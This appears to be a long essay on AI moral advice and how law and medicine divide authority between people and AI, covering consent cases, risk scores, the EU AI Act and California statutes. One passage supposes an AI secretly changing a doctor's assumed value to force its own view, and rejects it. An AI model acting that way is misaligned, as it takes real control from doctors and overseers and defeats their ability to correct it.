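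But people can be influenced by advice from a source they don't much trust. Landes and colleagues asked 189 people about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but some participants thought it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. They rated Shields as more reliable than the AI, yet his advice was no more persuasive.

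In a second study, 490 people gave their view on a dilemma, tried out an AI adviser, and then got its advice on the same dilemma. For half of them, the adviser started by giving absurd answers. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it told them to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. The adviser's later, normal advice on the dilemma was about as persuasive to these people as to those who had seen only sensible answers. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

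*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a similar result from 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their moral judgements towards the AI's advice.

People may also become more willing to take an AI's advice once they have seen some. In a second study by Meincke and colleagues, 72.6% of participants who had seen only the dilemmas said they would rather have advice from a human expert. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Part of the first drop may come from the wording of the question, because the first group said whose advice they would want and the others said which advice was more useful.

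If these results carry over to hospitals, letting a doctor override an AI on moral questions may be a weak safeguard. A doctor who says they don't trust the AI might still be swayed by its bad advice. An AI's growing popularity also wouldn't be evidence that its moral judgement was improving.

### Consistency and agreement with people

Researchers don't need to know the right answers to test whether an AI is consistent. Some earlier results were poor. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models favoured inaction over action even more strongly than people do. An AI with this bias might advise too many patients like B against surgery.

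Different models from the same company can also disagree. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models about a runaway trolley about to kill several people. In one version, the user can pull a lever to send it towards one person instead. In the other, the user can stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge. The study put each question to each model 1,000 times.

| Question | Answer | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
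|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever? | Yes | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| | No | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Push the man? | Yes | 0.0% | 40.1% |
| | No | 89.0% | 19.4% |

The remaining answers were evasions or refusals. At these rates, someone who asked GPT-4o twice about the lever would get one yes and one no about a quarter of the time. A hospital that switched from one model to the other could change its policy on sacrificing one person to save several without anyone deciding to.

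GPT-4o and o1-mini are old models by the standards of late 2026, so their mistakes are weak evidence about what newer systems can do. But papers published in 2026 don't settle the matter either:

- *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) kept each scenario the same and changed only the framing of the prompt. It concludes that models can't yet consistently reproduce their own moral reasoning.
- *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they explained their choices in a strangely uniform way across different dilemmas. Some also gave sophisticated moral justifications for choices that fitted a much less sophisticated stage of moral reasoning.
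- *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added distracting text, irrelevant details and earlier chat messages to moral questions, and measured how much the meaning of the models' responses changed. It reaches an optimistic conclusion about their moral competence.

These papers measure different things, so they could all be right. A model might ignore irrelevant details but still reason differently when a prompt suggests a different approach. The third paper's method could also miss some important changes, because two responses can discuss the same considerations in similar words but recommend opposite things.

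Giving models more time to reason may not help much. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested how context affects the moral judgements of 22 models, with their reasoning features switched off where possible. Switching them on made only a marginal difference.

Another way to test an AI is to compare its judgements with people's. The two often agree on easy questions. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, both models and most of the human participants rejected keeping money from a lost wallet or lying on a CV. But agreement on rankings can be misleading when a decision depends on exact values. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations were highly correlated with the average ratings of 940 people, but clearly differed from them in 52 situations.

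The same thing could happen with u. Suppose an AI estimated u at 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B, and both estimates were 0.10 too high. It would rank the two patients correctly, and its estimates would be perfectly correlated with the true values. But it would wrongly deny B surgery, because B's chance of recovery is 0.72, which is below the AI's estimate of u but above the true value of 0.65.

### Learning morality from text

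Many people doubt that an AI could be a good moral judge, however well it did on such tests, because it hasn't lived a human life. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accounts of human moral judgement usually include emotion, bodily experience, social learning and taking part in shared moral practices, as well as reasoning. It concludes that current language models lack moral competence if that requires concern for others and the ability to take responsibility. A nurse who has spent years with patients who depend on carers may understand their lives in a way that is hard to put into words, and an AI's training data won't include what nobody writes down.

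The usual reply is that an AI's training data contain more human experience than anyone could have in a lifetime. In *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, Falk quotes the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, who credits language models with "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations" because people can learn from only so many books and social experiences.

There is some evidence that models can learn moral concepts from text without being taught them directly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found representations of broad moral concerns inside models. But it also cites research showing that models' principles don't always match their judgements about particular cases, and that their moral justifications change depending on who appears to be asking.

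The argument from experience is stronger for some kinds of moral expertise than for others. An AI that feels no concern for anyone may be unable to act virtuously, but it could still make accurate judgements, just as it can forecast a patient's recovery without having been ill. Experience matters to a judge mainly as a source of information, and much of that information is in what people have written about their lives.

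A more serious problem is that people have also written down their moral mistakes. In the 1950s, many American doctors thought it was kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. An AI trained only on their writing would probably have learned to agree. Learning from many people can cancel out their individual errors but not the ones they share. To do better than its sources, the AI would have to notice that hiding a diagnosis conflicts with other things the doctors believed about honesty. People eventually noticed this, so perhaps an AI could too, but it would have to do more than match the judgements in its training data.

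The problem is smaller for u, because the AI could simply ask A instead of relying on what other people have written.

### What developers say about their models' moral judgement

Two of the largest AI developers have published documents that describe how their models should behave, and they don't want their models to act freely on their own moral views. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that the company's models must not take on enforcing laws or morality as a goal of their own, for example by becoming whistleblowers or vigilantes.

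Anthropic gives its Claude models more room for moral judgement. In the constitution it published for them in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be good and wise, and cares more about Claude's ethical practice than its ethical theorising. In Driver's terms, it is more interested in a good practitioner than a good analyst. The constitution allows Claude to refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but also tells it to keep a very strong preference for conventional behaviour, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. During the current period of AI development, human oversight of AI takes priority over Claude's other ethical judgements.

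Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it, and people need to be able to find and correct the problem. This reason for caution would apply even if Claude were an excellent moral judge, as long as nobody could confirm it. Anthropic accepts that Claude may come to understand some moral questions better than people do, and hopes that it would then use argument to help them understand too. In the surgery case, Claude could tell the doctor that it is wrong to assume a u of 0.60 for everyone, and could refuse to recommend operations on that basis, but it should not secretly change the figure, even if Claude is right.

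## How law and medicine allocate authority between people and machines

Courts, legislatures and hospitals have had to divide authority between experts and everyone else, even though philosophers disagree about how to do it. Their rules mostly leave the technical part of a decision to experts and give someone else the final say. The older rules concern doctors, expert witnesses and government agencies, and lawmakers are now writing similar ones for AI.

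### Doctors and patients

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a diabetic woman, was about to give birth in Scotland. Diabetic mothers tend to have large babies, and there was a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, didn't tell her about this risk. McLellan's policy was not to mention it because most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't think was in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and a lack of oxygen left him severely disabled.

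Under the Bolam test, a British doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did. In 1985 the House of Lords largely extended this test from treating patients to telling them about risks. The UK Supreme Court stopped applying it to the discussion of risks in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The court reasoned that doctors' expertise in what the risks are doesn't entitle them to decide whether to discuss them, because patients have the right to choose which risks to run and may have non-medical reasons for their choice. It added that medical training doesn't determine how much a doctor tells patients, so if doctors set the standard, the law would approve differences in how much they respect their patients.

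Doctors identify the risks, the courts decide what doctors must disclose, and the patient chooses. A doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any "material" risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. No percentage can settle whether a risk is material, because a 0.5% risk of a numb finger might matter a great deal to a pianist and hardly at all to someone else. A hospital therefore couldn't comply just by having an AI list every risk above 1%.

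The rule has exceptions for patients who don't want to know, for emergencies in which the patient can't decide, and for information that would seriously harm the patient's health. But doctors can't use the last exception to withhold information because they expect the patient to choose badly. In a separate judgment, Lady Hale wrote that McLellan's view of caesareans looked like a judgement that vaginal delivery was in some way morally preferable, rather than a purely medical view. This is a good example of what Veatch called the generalisation of expertise.

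In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, the UK Supreme Court (2023) limited how far this reasoning goes. A cardiologist hadn't offered a patient anti-inflammatory drugs because the patient had no relevant pain and no clear diagnosis of the condition they treat. The court held that the Bolam test still determines which treatments count as reasonable alternatives. If a doctor, supported by a responsible body of medical opinion, considers only four of ten possible treatments reasonable, the doctor has to tell the patient only about those four, even if the doctor knows that other responsible doctors would have offered one of the other six. Otherwise, the court reasoned, doctors would have to describe treatments they thought unsuitable, and patients would get too much information to use.

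The patient's side argued that this undermined the right to choose. The court disagreed, but the objection has some merit, because whether a treatment is reasonable can depend on how much risk is worth taking. In the surgery case, a doctor who put B's chance of recovery at 0.57 might consider surgery unreasonable and never mention it. B's u, the value B puts on life without surgery, would then not affect the decision. If an AI drew up the list of options, its assumptions about acceptable risk could restrict B's choice in the same way.

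### Expert witnesses and juries

American courts once barred witnesses from giving an opinion on the "ultimate issue", the question the jury has to answer. Rule 704 of the Federal Rules of Evidence ended that ban in 1975. An opinion is no longer objectionable just because it covers an ultimate issue, although judges can still exclude one that merely tells the jury what result to reach.

The drafters' notes give an example. A lawyer shouldn't ask a witness whether someone "had capacity to make a will", because the witness may not know the legal meaning of capacity. But the lawyer may ask whether the person could understand what they owned and who would naturally inherit it, and make a rational plan for dividing it. The second question gets the facts from the witness and leaves the legal standard to the court. Asking an AI for a patient's chance of recovery has the same advantage over asking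 whether the patient is a "good candidate" for surgery.

Congress added an exception in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. Under the exception, an expert in a criminal case may not give an opinion on whether the defendant had a mental state that is part of the crime or of a defence to it. A psychiatrist can describe the defendant's illness and its usual effects, but only the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury) can decide whether the defendant intended to kill. The exception guards against the mistake the trial judge made in *Davis v. Davis*, when he let a geneticist's evidence settle whether embryos were children.

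The US Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024). Border officers had found methamphetamine hidden in a car driven by Delilah Diaz, who said she didn't know it was there. A government expert testified that most drug couriers know what they are carrying. The majority allowed the testimony because it was about couriers in general, not Diaz. By the same reasoning, a court might admit an AI's estimate that 95% of drivers in similar cases knew about the drugs. Jurors would still have to decide whether Diaz knew, but many would probably feel that the estimate had already settled the question.

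### Agencies and courts

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts from 1984 accepted a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. One argument for this was that agencies know more about the subjects they regulate. The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case in which fishing companies objected to paying for observers that an agency required on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities, and that federal law requires courts to decide questions of law for themselves.

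Justice Kagan replied in dissent that many of these questions aren't purely legal. For example, a statute may treat proteins differently from other substances without specifying how long a chain of amino acids must be to count as a protein. A court needs biochemistry to answer that sensibly, so interpreting the statute is itself a composite decision.

The majority answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without having to defer to it. Congress can also give an agency discretion over a matter, and courts then check only that the agency stays within its limits. And agencies keep much of their authority over facts and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told lower courts to give agencies substantial deference on how they carry out environmental reviews.

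In *Loper Bright*, as in Montgomery's case, judges classified a disputed question as legal and so kept the authority to decide it. They may have been right both times, but the cases show that whoever divides a decision into parts can affect who decides each part. Judges can defend their role on the ground that the law assigns them the job of interpreting it, even when they know less about the subject than the agency does.

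### Risk scores in sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed the car had been used in a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the system for predicting reoffending that Lazar discusses, and they put him at high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS's developer kept its formula secret and because the scores described groups of offenders, not him.

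In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges use risk scores. A judge may consider the scores, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges about their limits and note that studies have questioned whether they label too many minority offenders high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

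The restrictions make sense because COMPAS estimates only the risk of reoffending, while a sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was. But if the other reasons must be enough to support the sentence without the score, it is hard to see what the score is allowed to change. A judge who was swayed by the score could find other reasons afterwards, and an appeal court would have no way to tell. Susienka claims in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that COMPAS has often become a stand-alone tool, although nobody intended this.

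### When a score counts as the decision

EU law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A German woman tried to use this right after a lender turned her down because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA refused to explain the score in detail. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

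The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. If only the lender's decision counted, applicants would have no way to find out how their score was calculated, because the lender couldn't explain it and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. An agency whose scores are used this way needs a legal ground for making automated decisions, such as the applicant's explicit consent.

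The same court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people are entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to score them, not just a complicated formula. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the underlying right as part of a wider revision of EU digital law.

The court in SCHUFA went further than the court in *Loomis* by considering who determined the result in practice, not just whose name was on the decision. By similar reasoning, an AI's recommendation not to operate could count as a decision if surgeons almost always followed it, even if a surgeon signed every form.

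### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act tries to make sure that the people in charge of an AI system can really control it. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, courts and medical devices. Their developers must design them so that the people overseeing them can, as appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong;
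- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee them.

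These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

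Article 14 gives people the power to override an AI but doesn't specify when they should use it. A system could comply with Article 14 whether a doctor using it always overrode the AI's estimate of a 0.80 chance of recovery or never did.

### California's 2026 laws

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use it if the person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. It must also give the employee written notice afterwards. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a union can agree to waive the law in a collective agreement, according to CalMatters'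 *SB 947* (2026).

The reviewer can corroborate the result using either the system's own data or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Suppose a system recommends firing someone for 12 absences. A reviewer who checks the attendance log will find 12 absences and confirm the result. Only a reviewer who talks to the employee or a supervisor would learn that the absences were for chemotherapy. The law seems to permit the reviewer to check only the system's own data, even though that check can't bring in context the data lacks.

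SB 947 is narrower than a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. He objected that the earlier bill would have burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", according to Elletson (2025) in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that the vetoed bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments. SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't stop an employer from letting an AI reject job applicants by itself, though other laws might.

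The statute doesn't define "primarily relies". Wisconsin's "determinative" and the EU court's "draws strongly" are just as hard to apply. A manager who reads every file and still follows the software 98 times out of 100 isn't relying on it solely, but may be relying on it primarily. We can't tell from the rate of agreement alone, because a careful manager would also agree with excellent software most of the time.

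Newsom signed AB 1979, a law on medical AI, on the same day. From 1 January 2027, clinics and hospitals must take reasonable steps to let licensed professionals exercise independent judgement when they use AI in caring for patients. Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots* explains that AI may not by itself perform a clinical function that requires a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The second ban covers a case that a simpler law might miss, where a person carries out the treatment but the AI makes all the choices. The law may also restrict software at the AMA's Level III, which starts an action by itself unless a physician steps in. Medical boards can enforce the law, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

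These laws rest partly on the idea that licensed people are competent and accountable for mistakes, but states disagree about how much human involvement that requires. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that Nevada bans companies from offering AI mental health chatbots, while Utah allows the chatbots if they disclose that they are AI. Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have banned AI psychotherapy and limited how far clinicians could rely on AI tools. Opponents had argued that the bill would force clinicians to keep reviewing and approving routine AI activity. Clinicians who have to approve hundreds of trivial outputs may well pay less attention to the few that matter.

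### Whether clinicians may reject an AI's ethical advice

Most of these rules assume that a professional can recognise when the AI is wrong. This is harder to assume when the AI is giving ethical advice to people who asked because they didn't know what to do. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, discuss proposals to train AI on cases that clinical ethicists have labelled acceptable or problematic, and then to use it in place of hospital ethicists. They argue that such a system would face a dilemma:

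- If clinicians may reject its advice, they will follow it only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking.
- If clinicians must follow its advice, nobody can stop it when it is wrong.

Byrnes and Robinson describe a real case in which a 17-year-old who had been HIV positive since birth refused to keep taking his medication. The nurses were unwilling either to let him go without it or to force him to take it. A human ethicist pointed out that forcing a patient to take a single life-saving dose can be right, but that this patient would have to be forced twice a day, indefinitely. The treatment could work in the long run only if he cooperated. Byrnes and Robinson think an AI could at most have shown that it gave his autonomy more weight than his health, without explaining why. If it had recommended forcing him to take the medication because of a gap in its training or a typing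 error, staff who had to obey it could not have corrected the mistake.

Hospitals find human ethicists' advice useful even though it isn't binding either. Byrnes and Robinson answer that ethicists give reasons, which clinicians then have to address, and can learn about the case by talking to the staff. They also consider having a language model supply the reasons, but object that its explanation would not be the actual basis of the recommendation. They compare this to a doctor who recommends a caesarean in order to get to the golf course and might search online for a respectable medical reason.

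This objection is weaker than it looks, because the nurses could check for themselves whether using force twice a day was different from using it for a single dose, regardless of who or what raised the point, or why. The dilemma also overlooks people who are undecided. A team that sees equally good arguments on both sides could reasonably let a reliable adviser's view decide the matter, and Landes and colleagues found that AI advice does change people's moral views. However, a hospital can't easily establish whether an AI is reliable on moral questions.

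A hospital could also send a case to a human ethicist whenever the staff and the AI disagreed. Byrnes and Robinson think that keeping ethicists on staff defeats the purpose, which is to save money. But if the staff and the AI disagreed in 15 cases out of 100, several small hospitals could share one ethicist. This wouldn't catch cases where the staff and the AI made the same mistake, so the ethicist should also review a sample of the cases where they agreed. In California, AB 1979 would probably protect a clinician who rejected an AI's ethical advice about treatment, since it protects independent professional judgement.

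### Formal and real authority

Susienka argues that people should make some high-stakes decisions even if an AI would reach the same conclusions. She thinks respect for someone sentenced to life in prison requires the judge to appreciate what the sentence means for a human life and to take responsibility for it, which she calls bearing the moral weight. A judge who signs whatever the software recommends doesn't bear that weight either, so her argument applies to a careless human as much as to an AI, and it matters whether the person the law names as the decider really decides.

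The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave a clear account of the difference in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager has formal authority over which project to choose, and a subordinate can propose one. Either of them may or may not find out which projects are good:

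1. If the manager finds out, which happens with probability E, she picks the project she likes best.
2. If she doesn't but the subordinate does, which happens with probability e, she approves his proposal, because she expects it to be better than doing nothing.
3. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

If the two find out independently, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. When E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, he effectively makes 72% of the decisions and she makes 20%, although she has the right to make them all. An AI can produce a recommendation for every patient, so its e is close to 1. If a doctor has time to look into only 20 patients out of 100 and approves the AI's recommendation for the rest, the AI has real authority over those 80.

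The doctor may be right to approve the AI's recommendations without checking them if the AI is competent and its goals roughly match the doctor's. But an AI that assumes a u of 0.60 for everyone isn't following A's preferences, so a doctor who approves its recommendations unread also gives it real authority over the moral part of the decision.

Real authority can shift substantially without any change in the formal rules. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine claims.

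Espinal Maya (2026) applies the distinction to AI at work in *From Automation to Augmentation*. The paper suggests that an AI's better information gives it potential for formal authority, while a worker's knowledge of the context gives the worker real authority. But in Aghion and Tirole's model, information is a source of real authority whoever has it. Only the organisation or the law can confer formal authority. Espinal Maya also found that just 14 of 120 papers on people and AI at work had direct evidence about who should have decision authority.

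### Who still gathers the information

Aghion and Tirole also show that the more often a manager makes the choice herself, the less her subordinate investigates projects, because he gains less from doing so. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans applied this idea to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their model, an organisation can give a decision to a person or to an AI whose choices are closer than the person's to what the organisation wants. But it may also need the person to work out the consequences of each choice, and the person has less reason to do that if the AI will decide.

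In a simplified example with invented numbers, a doctor can spend time learning about patients' home lives, and then either the doctor or the AI decides.

| Who decides | Does the doctor ask about home life? | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | 90 |
| Doctor | Yes | 86 |
| AI | No | 80 |

With the same information, the AI decides better than the doctor. But if the doctor stops asking patients questions once the AI is in charge, the hospital makes 80 right decisions instead of 86. If asking each patient adds the same benefit on average, the AI should decide only if the doctor still asks more than 60% of patients.

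Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that an organisation that needs a person's effort is more likely to leave the decision with that person, and may even invest less in making the AI reliable. An experiment in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) gives some support to the second conclusion. Professional recruiters who used a better AI to assess job applications put in less effort and were less accurate than recruiters who used a worse one.

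Instead of buying a bad AI, a hospital could pay a nurse to ask about home life, or stop the AI from making a recommendation until someone has filled in the answers. The model is a stronger argument against handing over a decision when nobody can specify in advance what information to collect, because a hospital then can't easily check whether a doctor has stopped noticing things.

### How often people override, and whether it helps

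In a yes-or-no decision where both mistakes are equally bad, overriding an AI improves the results only if more than half of the overrides are right. How often people override an AI is weak evidence of whether they are right to. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts. The alerts came from fairly simple systems, and many were trivial, so overriding most of them could have been sensible.

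Studies that track outcomes give less support to the people who override. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a test to predict which applicants would do well in low-skilled service jobs. Managers could make exceptions to the test's recommendations, but those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner.

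*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. It estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to striking recent events. This fits the New York bail study, in which what judges saw beyond the records made their decisions worse on average, but it also shows that a few people's overrides can be valuable even when the average override is not.

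People can also fail to override a machine when they should. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced often followed wrong suggestions, though they were trained to read scans without help, and their accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%.

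These results are a problem for laws that treat a human reviewer as a safeguard, because reviewers may override good recommendations and approve bad ones. They don't show that reviewers should lose the power to override, since the best bail judges used it well and someone has to be able to stop a faulty system. A hospital could record overrides, tell doctors how theirs turned out, and ask them to name the fact they think the AI missed.

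These studies all measured overrides against outcomes such as missed court dates, how long workers stayed in their jobs, or what a scan showed, so they can't be used to assess someone who overrides an AI because of what matters to the patient.
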